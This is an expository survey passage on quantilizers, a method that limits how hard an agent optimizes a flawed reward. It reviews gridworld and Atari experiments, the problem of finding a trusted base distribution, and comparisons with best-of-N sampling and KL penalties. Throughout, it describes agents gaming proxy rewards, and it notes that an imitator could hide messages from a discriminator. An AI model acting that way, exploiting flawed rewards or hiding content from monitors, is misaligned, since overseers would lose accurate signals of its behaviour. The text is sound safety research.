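Choosing at random helps because false rewards do the most damage when they are in the states that a maximizer prefers. It would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this strategy to randomizing the input to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. A programmer who doesn't know what lists to expect can shuffle each one first, so that no particular list is consistently slow to sort.

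### Why other kinds of randomness don't help

Many learning agents behave randomly some of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but on a small share of steps it picks one at random. A soft-max agent may take any action but is more likely to take those it rates more highly. Neither has the same protection, because both randomize over actions rather than over the states the agent ends up in.

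Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. The first has an honest reward just below 1, while the second is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One action leads to the first state and all the others lead to the second. If there are 100 actions, an agent that chose each equally often would spend 99 per cent of its time in the corrupt state. Epsilon-greedy and soft-max agents spend even more time there because they rate the 99 actions more highly. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one.

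Sampling from the highest-scoring policies can fail for a similar reason. Suppose only one corrupt state has a high observed reward, but there are many ways to reach and leave it. Many policies will then score highly by visiting that state, and choosing randomly among them changes only the route. Taylor's limit on hidden costs still holds, but it is a random policy's expected cost divided by q. Because a random policy sometimes visits the corrupt state, a small q can make the limit too high to be useful.

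The paper's general agent avoids this by sampling from policies that get their rewards from different states. It estimates how much of each policy's reward comes from each state, then assigns separate groups of states to different policies. Every state in a group must contribute at least a set amount to its policy's reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy assigned to that state. A policy that collects reward from many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single, possibly corrupt state.

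This agent's regret also has a limit, but the limit is often weak. If the agent has to travel between rewarding states, it spends little time in any of them, and no group qualifies unless the minimum is very low. The agent also has to evaluate every policy, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ fixed policies even with only 25 states and five actions in each. Everitt and colleagues describe the design as unsuitable for practical use.

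### The gridworld simulations

The test placed the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles, where it could move in four directions or stay put. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The comparison agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

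| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, soft-max | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The epsilon-greedy agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was about 0.92 in every grid. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents' observed rewards were almost the same, so no one could have told from those rewards alone which agents were failing.

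Each quantilizing agent picks one tile and stays there, so the averages combine very good runs with worthless ones. An average of 0.765 means that about 85 per cent of the runs ended on a goal tile and most of the others on the corrupt one. A designer who builds a single robot gets the result of one run, which could be far from the average.

The results with one goal tile are odd. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three values of δ allow the same tiles, and the agent should choose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile. Its average should then be about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to this. But with one goal and δ = 0.8, the agent ended up on the corrupt tile about 19 times in 20, far too often to be chance. The paper doesn't explain this. The simulated agent probably differed from the definition.

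The grids also don't meet the theorem's requirement that at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, since at most four of the 25 tiles do. In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues report only the grid with four goals, though they warn that losses may be much larger when good states are scarce.

The researchers were more optimistic about the boat race. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up that much of its score could probably choose from many ways to win. But where possible, they preferred to give the agent a second source of information. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is really worth anything. If the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2m different states, most of the answers must be correct, and the agent doesn't need to quantilize.

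### Carey's three games

Carey's experiments were closer to Taylor's proposal because they used human behaviour as the base distribution. Carey published them at an ICLR workshop on safe machine learning in 2019. He altered three standard test environments so that the agent's score was only a proxy for the true score.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the maximizer did |
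|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step until the car reaches the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | 1 for every step, plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

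The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car games by hand. Carey and a student volunteer controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from a keyboard for a total of about four hours. (The paper lists 1,462 and 2,273 demonstrations for them, 100 short of its total.) The pinball games came from a large public collection of human play on the Atari 2600 console. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues assembled it to help agents learn from people (*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, 2017).

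Carey trained each quantilizer on its top fraction of the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what the player would do in each situation. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy. These maximizers used SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball. Carey chose SARSA because it could learn to drive the car to the finish when he rewarded it for the true score, so its failure under the proxy wasn't due to a lack of ability.

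The quantilizers got a better true score than the maximizer in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so their advantage over the maximizer in those two games is no evidence that selecting the best demonstrations helped. Quantilizing clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Carey's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but of those baselines, only the maximizers did worse than the quantilizers in all three games.

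The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q were tested. The text gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, while the graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear improvement over imitation came at a value outside the range in the text. Each result in the graph comes from five training runs.

### Why the results differ from the theory

Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. In theory, it should have worked best in Video Pinball, because that is the only one of the three games where the true score can't be higher than the proxy.

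The amount of data is part of the explanation. At q = 0.01, Mountain Car has only nine demonstrations left and Video Pinball about four, compared with Hopper's 38. An agent trained on so few demonstrations will soon reach a situation that none of them covers. A smaller q improves the demonstrations' average proxy score but makes it harder to learn from them, and Taylor's theorems don't account for this difficulty.

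The trained networks also didn't reproduce the demonstrations accurately. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score can't fall as q gets smaller. Carey found that the score rose in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. The pinball agents were evidently not playing like the top fraction of the human players, so their results are better evidence about the difficulty of learning pinball by imitation than about Taylor's rule.

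In Hopper, the networks predicted whether the player would push each joint forwards, push it backwards or leave it alone. The agent used the average of these predictions instead of choosing its moves at random. If half of the players pushed a joint forwards and half pushed it backwards, the agent would leave the joint still, a move that none of the players made and that the probability-ratio cap doesn't cover.

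The success in Hopper probably had a simpler cause. In the human demonstrations, the hopper tended to get a better true score when it leaned further forward. The top 1 per cent by lean were therefore better examples of hopping, and Carey had expected an agent trained on them to beat one trained on all of them. The maximizer used the same measure but leaned until it fell over. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since lean was a useful proxy only within the range of human play.

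### What remained untested

Carey plotted the hidden loss for each value of q, but neither study compared such losses with the 1/q limit or tested whether designers could choose a good setting in advance. The researchers could see the true score for every setting, which designers who need a quantilizer can't do.

The tests also left out the kind of agent that worried Taylor, one that can find effective but harmful plans that people would rarely try. Carey's quantilizers did no planning and only copied selected human games. A stronger test would give a capable planner a human base distribution and a flawed score, then check whether quantilizing let it outperform people without exploiting the flaw.

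Carey mentions a 2017 study in which Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilizing as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. Their proxy was the model's predicted performance, so the errors came from the model rather than from a badly written goal. Carey says they didn't analyse in much detail why the method worked.

Everitt and colleagues left several extensions to future work, including environments with infinitely many states and agents whose actions can change which rewards are false. They also asked whether an efficient quantilizing agent could keep the guarantee.

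In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues tested ways to keep agents close to a base policy. They listed quantilizers as an alternative but didn't test them. Their results suggest that the benefit of staying close varies greatly between tasks. In a traffic simulation, an unrestrained agent raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway, so that the cars waiting there never moved. With the best penalty for straying from the base policy, the agent didn't do this, and it improved on that policy by 84 per cent as much as an agent trained on the true objective. In a simulation of pandemic restrictions, the figure was only 21 per cent, even though the researchers had used the true score to choose the penalty's strength.

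## The need for a trusted distribution, and why few took the idea up

Carey could test quantilizers on pinball because other researchers had already collected hundreds of human games. Nobody had a comparable dataset for the tasks Taylor had in mind, such as curing cancer. The base distribution must have low expected hidden harm, since quantilizing can multiply that harm by up to 1/q. It must also give useful actions enough probability for some of them to reach the top fraction, and the agent needs a practical way to sample from it.

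It is hard to make a distribution both safe and useful. If the task is to cure a disease, a distribution that consists only of doing nothing is safe but useless. Daring medical experiments might include a cure, but one picked at random would be too dangerous for any hospital to carry out. Taylor and colleagues (2016) called this the main problem with quantilizers. Designers must find a distribution in which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1 per cent will probably solve the task. Three years later, *Embedded Agency* still treated the source of such distributions as an open question.

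### Candidates for the distribution

The simplest candidate for a trusted distribution gives every action the same probability. One forum commenter considered a humanoid robot meant to make coffee. Almost all random commands to its motors would leave it twitching on the floor, which is fairly safe but produces no coffee. If the task takes 100 commands and one command in ten is right at each step, a random series succeeds one time in 10¹⁰⁰. A quantilizer with a q that small selects from almost everything the robot could physically do, including any harmful plans that score well.

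Recorded human actions are a much better starting point. The same commenter imagined people steering the robot with a joystick and making coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would always succeed if the score ranked successful attempts first. It would make no action more than four times as likely as it was when people steered.

Recordings contain only what people have already done. An agent choosing among Carey's 3,835 Hopper games can do no better than the best of them, which limits it to about 12 bits of selection. Recordings also pass on people's blind spots. If doctors routinely overlook a side effect and the score overlooks it too, the agent has no way to learn about it.

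A model that learned to imitate people could act in situations that the recordings don't cover. In 2016 nobody knew how to train one reliably. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Taylor, discusses generative adversarial networks, which pair an imitator with a distinguisher. The imitator might draw pictures while the distinguisher guesses which pictures came from a person. If the distinguisher is less capable than the imitator, the imitator could put something very unlike human work into a picture, as long as it was too subtle for the distinguisher to notice. Taylor gives the example of hidden messages, which may be far easier to insert than to detect.

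A more capable distinguisher has the opposite problem. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them. If an imitator built screwdrivers but lacked the exact shades of paint used in the examples, the distinguisher would recognise its screwdrivers by their colour, however good they were.

Small errors in an imitator matter more once an agent selects among its outputs. If the imitator gives a tiny probability to a plan that no person would attempt, and that plan has the highest score, a 0.001-quantilizer may follow it 1,000 times as often as the imitator would.

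A perfect imitator might not work either. Another commenter asked what would happen if machine learning could predict a person's choice almost with certainty. If the predicted action had a probability of 0.999999, a 0.1-quantilizer would do anything else at most one time in 100,000, so the scores given to actions would hardly affect its choice. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's uncertainty and not the range of things the person might do.

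One commenter replied that people often fail to follow a good plan only because they don't think of it. Designers could therefore ask what the person would do in slightly different circumstances, for example if the options came in another order, the room were a little colder or the person had just thought of a random word. These changes could distort some decisions, such as whether to wear a jacket, but the commenter expected the method to work in most cases. Someone else suggested giving each action a probability based on its impact instead of modeling people. That might produce a safe distribution, but low impact alone is no reason to expect an action to be useful.

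### Why hard tasks weaken the guarantee

Let s be the share of the base distribution that truly solves a task, and let h be the share that scores just as well but does harm. If the designers set q to s + h, the agent keeps only these actions, and its chance of doing harm is:

h / (s + h)

In the table, h stays at one in 100 million while the task gets progressively harder. The last column gives the average number of draws needed to find one true solution.

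| Share that solves the task (s) | Chance of harm | Draws per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 91% | 1 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.99% | 1 trillion |

The guarantee holds in every row. In the fourth row, the base distribution does harm one time in 100 million, and the agent can multiply this by up to about 91 million. The risk could therefore be as high as 91 per cent, a limit too loose to help anyone decide whether to switch the agent on.

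A larger q would not help. At q = 0.001, the agent in the fourth row would do harm one time in 100,000, solve the task one time in a million, and accomplish nothing the rest of the time. There would still be ten harmful actions for every solution. Only a better distribution or a better score can change that ratio. If a team of specialists were 1,000 times as likely as ordinary people to solve the task, and no more likely to do harm, using their actions as the base distribution would reduce the risk from 91 per cent to 1 per cent.

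The table assumes that h stays the same as the task gets harder. This won't always be true, since a harder task may also be harder to fake. But some harmful actions get a high score by interfering with the measurement, and these need not become rarer. For example, falsifying the results of a drug trial takes about as much skill for a cold remedy as for a cancer cure.

Taylor's forum post of September 2015 ended by asking how an organization could use a conservative agent to greatly reduce the risk from AI, perhaps by shutting down rogue AI projects, and what capabilities this would take. Ordinary human behaviour includes very few plans that would reduce the risk that much. Participants in a later forum discussion described a quantilizer as safe when it acts like a slightly lucky human. It might also work much faster than a human, but being slightly lucky may not be enough for the tasks people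 most want help with.

In a 2019 forum post, Carey listed conditions that a task would have to meet. The task must satisfy the assumptions behind the guarantee and offer enough gain over imitation, and doing somewhat better than the human demonstrators must be enough. Carey thought it would be very welcome if a task of great strategic importance met these conditions, but he considered the question open until someone ran experiments.

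### Butterfly effects

The calculation for hard tasks treats nearly all ordinary actions as harmless. Taylor was unsure even of this, because small decisions can have large, distant effects. A person who leaves home a minute late may change who meets whom that day, and such changes could add up to a very different future.

In one of Taylor's definitions, an action's hidden cost is how much worse it leaves the world than doing nothing would, or zero if it makes the world better. Distant benefits therefore can't offset distant harm in the guarantee, so the limit on hidden costs can be too high to be useful.

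Butterfly effects are less certain to make the agent behave worse. They do so only if the agent's score favours actions with harmful distant effects, as might happen with a very capable agent that could foresee those effects. Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

Because of this concern, Carey considered only imitation safe for agents that act freely in the world. He found some consolation in the fact that researchers could still work on imitating human reasoning, for example by emulating brains or dividing a problem into many small steps. But he expected such systems to think faster than people, not better.

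### When a setting of q exists at all

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier criticized satisficers, described how quantilizers can fail even when the designers have a base distribution. He imagined plotting every action by its proxy score and by the gap between that score and its true value. In the favourable case, the plot has many mediocre actions and fewer good ones, all with small gaps, and very few actions with extreme scores and enormous gaps. With a suitable q, the quantilizer then selects mostly good actions.

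In the same plot, the agent usually picks something mediocre if q is too large, and nearly everything it might pick comes from the thin tail if q is too small. Armstrong also considered a plot in which a high score always comes with a large gap. No value of q helps there, a failure he attributed mainly to the proxy. Designers can't draw these plots for a real task, because they would need to know the true value of every action.

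Armstrong suggested changing the task so that a safe solution is easy to find. If an AI has to make one paper clip, its designers could cap its utility at one paper clip and give it simple machinery for melting and stretching steel, and arms to operate it. People can see how to make a paper clip with this equipment, so at least one safe plan exists, and there are probably many similar ones. This raises s in the earlier calculation. Armstrong acknowledged that the approach relies on people's ability to predict what will work. The approach also helps least with problems that people can't already solve.

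### No known way to train one

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more practical objection in reply to Taylor's original post. He saw no efficient algorithm for sampling from the top fraction in general, and he was unsure how anyone would train such an agent. Developers normally train a model on an objective they can calculate. Here the objective includes a hidden cost that nobody can measure, so they could not train a good quantilizer in the usual way, even if a simple type of model could be one.

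Christiano proposed protecting only against costs that an efficient program could learn to recognize. Developers could then train two models together, one that chooses actions and one that searches for costs on which the first does badly. He thought this was close to existing methods for learning from demonstrations and that researchers could start testing it almost immediately.

Taylor answered that simple sampling works when q is not too small, but Christiano had been thinking of smaller values. In the table above, the larger values of q need about a thousand draws per solution, which is manageable for many tasks. The smaller ones need as many as a billion, which usually isn't manageable if each draw is a long plan that someone has to evaluate. Christiano's version might make smaller values of q practical, but it loses the original guarantee, which held for every possible cost function.

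### Quantilizing the choice of distribution

In 2018 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, asked whether an AI could learn which distribution was safe. The AI would learn by searching for hypotheses that fit the available feedback, and a thorough search may find one that fits for the wrong reasons. Demski therefore proposed quantilizing this search too, an idea he called "recursive quantilization". That requires a safe distribution over distributions, which the AI would also have to learn, and so on without end. The system would start out very unsure of what was safe, optimize very little and ask people questions. Demski introduced the idea as fairly hopeless but worth exploring.

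His main worry was the feedback people would have to give. They can judge whether a plan looks suspicious, but judging a distribution over plans is much harder, because they have to look at typical and atypical examples and also check that the code behind the distribution isn't pursuing some goal of its own. At the next level, they would have to judge distributions over distributions.

Demski gave a fuller design in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). It selects among question-answering systems, each of which can answer ordinary questions, propose a safe distribution over such systems and propose a way to score them. People supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule. The procedure then works as follows:

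1. Quantilize to get a new distribution over question-answering systems.
2. Draw two systems from it independently.
3. Ask one of them for a scoring rule and the other for a safe distribution.
4. Quantilize again with these, and repeat until another round makes no difference.

No system judges itself, so one system may catch another's mistakes. Human feedback always determines the first round, but later systems may interpret it less literally. After each round, a practical version would train a fast model to approximate the distribution. This borrows from Christiano's iterated amplification, a proposal for building capable systems by repeatedly having a person work with the current system's help and training a new system to match the result.

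By the end of the same post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. If a safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, the risk in one round is at most c / q, but this limit grows with each round, much as it does when an agent quantilizes many choices separately. The actual risk could be much lower if each round produced systems that were better at recognizing catastrophes, but Demski could not show that they would improve fast enough.

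His other objection is a version of the hard-task problem. Only a tiny share of possible question-answering systems would fit the human feedback well and lead towards human values. Many more would lead towards other, equally coherent values. These fit the feedback badly, but if they are catastrophic, c is larger than the q needed to find a good system. The limit c / q is then above 1 and gives no guarantee. The designers would have to build into the initial distribution most of what they had hoped the AI would work out.

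A comment under *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes two repairs. The scheme could sample only systems close to the current one, and it could stop unless each new system had, say, half the risk of the last. If the first round had a risk of 0.1 per cent, all the later rounds together would add less than another 0.1 per cent. But the risk estimates would come from the earlier systems, so one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. A system could also be close to the current one in almost every answer and still recommend a scoring rule that makes its successors reverse their values.

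### Why so few researchers worked on it

LessWrong's index lists eight posts on quantilizers from September 2015 to the end of 2021, by five authors. Taylor, Kosoy and Demski wrote two each. The index omits Armstrong's 2017 post and doesn't cover conference papers, such as those by Everitt and colleagues and by Carey. Even so, this is little work for an idea that Carey considered one of the best innovations in AI safety so far.

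In 2019, Carey wrote that he thought quantilization was neglected partly because researchers were not clear about what problem it solves that other algorithms don't. This was his impression from working in the field, and he cited no evidence for it. His post and paper defined that problem, but the index contains only two more posts from the following three years, one by Demski that raised doubts and another that called quantilizers a failure. If confusion had been the main obstacle, Carey's work should have attracted more followers.

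MIRI's own loss of interest is better documented. In July 2016, MIRI announced a research agenda on machine learning and planned to spend about half its time on it. Mild optimization was one of the agenda's eight topics, so an even split would have given it about a sixteenth of MIRI's time. A year later, a MIRI newsletter (2017) reported that Taylor and another researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, had left and that research priorities had shifted. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirmed that MIRI had reduced its work on the agenda, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The people working on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

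This explains why MIRI, where the idea originated, stopped developing it, though the remark about tractability concerned the whole agenda and not quantilizers in particular. MIRI turned to the theory of embedded agents and to new projects that involved more programming. It remained interested in the underlying problem, and listed a clearer understanding of Goodhart's law among its achievements of 2017. It had also begun to keep many of its results private, so the public record may understate how much its researchers did on quantilizers after 2016.

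Outside MIRI, researchers who wanted to combine imitation with optimization had simpler methods. Carey found that the published algorithms all used a weighted sum of a reward for imitating and a reward for succeeding. These algorithms were not designed to handle errors in the reward, but developers could train them with standard tools. The simpler methods probably drew attention away from quantilizers, although no source shows anyone choosing between the two.

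Some researchers also wanted a different kind of solution. In the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one participant rejected the demand for a method that would work at any level of capability. He preferred to notice when a method stopped working, fix it and continue. For example, an AI could fall back on a safe default policy whenever it met a situation outside an approved list, and its developers could extend the list over time. A researcher with this outlook has less use for a worst-case guarantee.

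Criticisms of quantilization published before 2022 mostly concern the base distribution, repeated choices and the lack of an efficient algorithm. They give little support to a later commenter's claim that the field had recognized quantilization as a dead end because even a modest goal can bring an AI into conflict with people.

The missing distribution is probably the most important of these reasons. Taylor and her co-authors called it the main problem within a year of the first paper, and Demski's attempt to get around it ended in doubt. The claim that it kept other researchers away is an inference, but the timing supports it. LessWrong's index lists another 11 posts from July 2022 to June 2025, and the first is about using models that imitate human output, such as language models, as the base distribution. Interest in AI safety was also growing quickly in those years, so some of the increase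 would probably have happened anyway.

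## Best-of-N sampling and KL penalties compared with quantilizing

While quantilizers attracted few researchers, developers of language models were working on a similar problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and a computer can easily sample from this distribution. To get better answers, developers use people's ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The predicted rating is a proxy utility, and the answers can get worse if developers optimize for it too strongly.

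Developers commonly use a reward model in one of two ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning trains the model to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both methods treat the original model as a base distribution, as a quantilizer would, but they limit different things.

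### Best-of-N has a quantilizer's cap

Best-of-N can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it. If the original model gives answer a with probability D(a), the chance of drawing it at least once is at most N × D(a). Best-of-N therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap, so the same limit on hidden costs applies.

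The argument doesn't depend on the scores. Any rule that returns one of N independent draws obeys the cap, even if it always picks the worst one. The scores only determine how the rule spreads probability among the answers. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-N returns an answer at or below quantile u only if all N draws are at or below it, which has a probability of uᴺ. The derivative of this gives the factor by which best-of-N changes the probability of an answer at quantile u:

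N × uᴺ⁻¹

For N = 10, best-of-N sampling multiplies an action's probability by 10 at the very top of the ranking, by 3.9 at the 90th percentile and by 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies it by 10 everywhere above the 90th percentile and by zero below it.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact formula for a finite list of answers, including ties. The formula multiplies an answer's original probability by uᴺ⁻¹ and by a correction factor between 1 and N. The correction is close to N for good answers that are individually unlikely. Most long answers are this unlikely, so the simpler formula is usually accurate for them.

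In the trading example, best-of-10 would choose market manipulation (plan E) 0.996 per cent of the time, almost as often as the 0.1-quantilizer's 1 per cent. But its average score is 5.27, compared with the quantilizer's 6.22, because nearly a third of its batches contain nothing better than plan B.

### Two measures of distance

The KL divergence of an agent's distribution Q from the base distribution D is:

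KL = Σ Q(a) × log(Q(a) / D(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the cut-off doesn't split an action, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it might take by 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats at q = 0.1. For best-of-N, let u be the fraction of the original model's answers that score no higher than the one returned. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 nats at N = 10. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but later proofs showed that it is an upper bound. For example, if the original model already gives the best answer nine times in ten, the KL divergence of best-of-10 is only about 0.1 nats.

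The table compares the two rules when each individual answer has a low probability. The average quantile is N/(N + 1) for best-of-N and 1 − q/2 for a quantilizer.

| Rule | Average quantile | Largest probability ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/11 | 0.909 | 5.5 | 1.70 |
| Best-of-19 | 0.950 | 19 | 2.00 |

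With the same cap, the quantilizer reaches a higher average quantile, as follows from Taylor's optimality theorem. Best-of-N needs nearly twice the cap to match it, but has the lower KL divergence for a given average quantile. The quantilizer is the better choice for designers who fear a rare harmful answer and don't know which answer it is. A low KL divergence is useful for other reasons. Sessa and colleagues note that staying close to the original model also helps it retain what it learned earlier.

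### What a KL penalty allows

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average score minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the best distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score. Unless the scores have a maximum, there is no fixed cap on how much more likely an answer can become.

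A direct limit on KL divergence doesn't put a fixed cap on the probability ratio either. It limits the average logarithm of that ratio, so a few answers can have very large ratios if the ratios for the rest stay close to 1. In the trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.21 nats from human traders. An agent that maximized its average score under the same KL limit would manipulate the market 42 per cent of the time, more than 400 times as often as the traders, and would score 42.9 on average. If each manipulation did 100 units of hidden damage, its true average would be about 1.15, which is worse than imitating the traders.

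In OpenAI's early experiments on tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before performance on the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws to move that far. Suppose the original model gives some harmful answer one time in a million. In the worst case, a model constrained only by a KL limit of 10 nats could give that answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for best-of-60,000 and 2.2 per cent for a quantilizer with the same KL divergence.

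A KL limit offers some protection if hidden costs have a maximum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality which implies that the average of a reward between 0 and R can rise by at most R × √(KL/2). The same inequality applies to hidden costs, so with a KL limit of 0.02 nats, the probability of a harmful outcome can rise by at most 10 percentage points. With a KL limit of 2 nats, the inequality allows a rise of 100 percentage points, so it guarantees no protection.

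Even a reward model with a small average error can be dangerous to train against. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rarely gives bad answers and a judge that mistakenly scores them above good ones. Training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(γ/β), where γ is the gap between the two scores and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If bad answers start at one in 1,000, they become 52 per cent of the output when γ is seven times β, and 96 per cent when it is ten times β.

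Checking the judge on ordinary answers would probably not reveal the problem, for the same reason that a sample of human trading plans may contain no manipulation. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label answers from a distribution that gives more weight to answers that training might make common. In their experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on the original model's answers did not.

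### Using ranks instead of scores

The KL-penalized trading agent manipulates the market so often because E's score is so much higher than the others. If E scored 10 instead of 100, the agent would favour it much less. Best-of-N, like a quantilizer, uses only the order of the scores.

Sessa and colleagues showed that, without ties, best-of-N is the solution to a KL-penalized problem in which the reward is log u and the penalty strength β is 1/(N − 1). The exponential rule then multiplies an answer's probability by exp((N − 1) × log u), which is uᴺ⁻¹. This reward strongly discourages bad answers but increases little near the top. Moving from the median to the 99th percentile adds 0.68, while moving from there to the top adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking than ordinary training.

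Best-of-N sampling and KL penalties rarely match exactly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous scores, the two methods give the same distribution only if the scores behave like a shifted and rescaled log u. It also proves that the difference per token (word-piece) disappears for very long answers, under certain assumptions about the model and the reward. But N must grow exponentially with the length of the answer. A shift of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens corresponds to about 22,000 draws.

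Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that it needs to draw only one answer each time. Their method can repeat a small step, such as imitating the best of two answers from a recent version of the model. Ten perfect rounds of that best-of-two step would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, and the cap would also rise to 1,024.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL penalty, however strict, can make a flawed reward safe if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. An agent can then raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

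Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and one answer in a trillion scores above a million. If the agent gives such answers one time in 100,000 and behaves normally otherwise, its average score rises to about 22, while the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. These answers are now 10 million times as likely. If their high scores are due to error, they bring no real benefit, and any expected harm from them is also 10 million times as large. A 0.1-quantilizer could make them at most 10 times as likely.

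If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, weakening the KL penalty improves the true value, and does so without limit if the true value has no maximum. Both conditions matter. In one of the paper's examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for mediocre ones it has light-tailed noise that averages to zero. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre answers that the reward model overrates.

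Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that chooses at random among all answers scoring above a threshold. They suggest that this agent could represent a satisficer. It is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of answers above the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails than they do, the average true value returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. The AI Safety Camp team had found much the same when extreme errors were common. The quantilizer's cost guarantee still holds for any fixed q, but the benefit of quantilizing disappears as q approaches zero.

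The reward models the researchers tested seemed to have light tails. They scored random strings with a small and a medium-sized reward model, and used the medium one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so this was an inefficient way to exploit the reward.

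Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain these models' failures. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the errors depend on the quality of the answer, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes they don't. Other rewards may well have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns, which Taylor's trading agent would try to maximize.

### Why more draws can give worse answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens to best-of-N as N grows. They measure a reward model's quality by ε, its root-mean-square error on the original model's answers, and compare best-of-N with some better policy. That policy's "uniform coverage" coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which it raises any answer's probability relative to the original model. Taylor limits the same ratio, but here it describes the comparison policy rather than best-of-N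 itself. If the comparison policy is a quantilizer, C is 1/q.

When N is at least C and scores lie between 0 and R, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times:

R × exp(−N/C) + ε × √N

The first term covers the chance that none of the draws is good enough. It shrinks quickly as N grows. With C = 10 and N = 50, the exponential is below 1 per cent. The second term covers errors in the reward model, and it keeps growing with N. More draws bring in rarer answers, and if the reward model overrates some of them, best-of-N will eventually select one.

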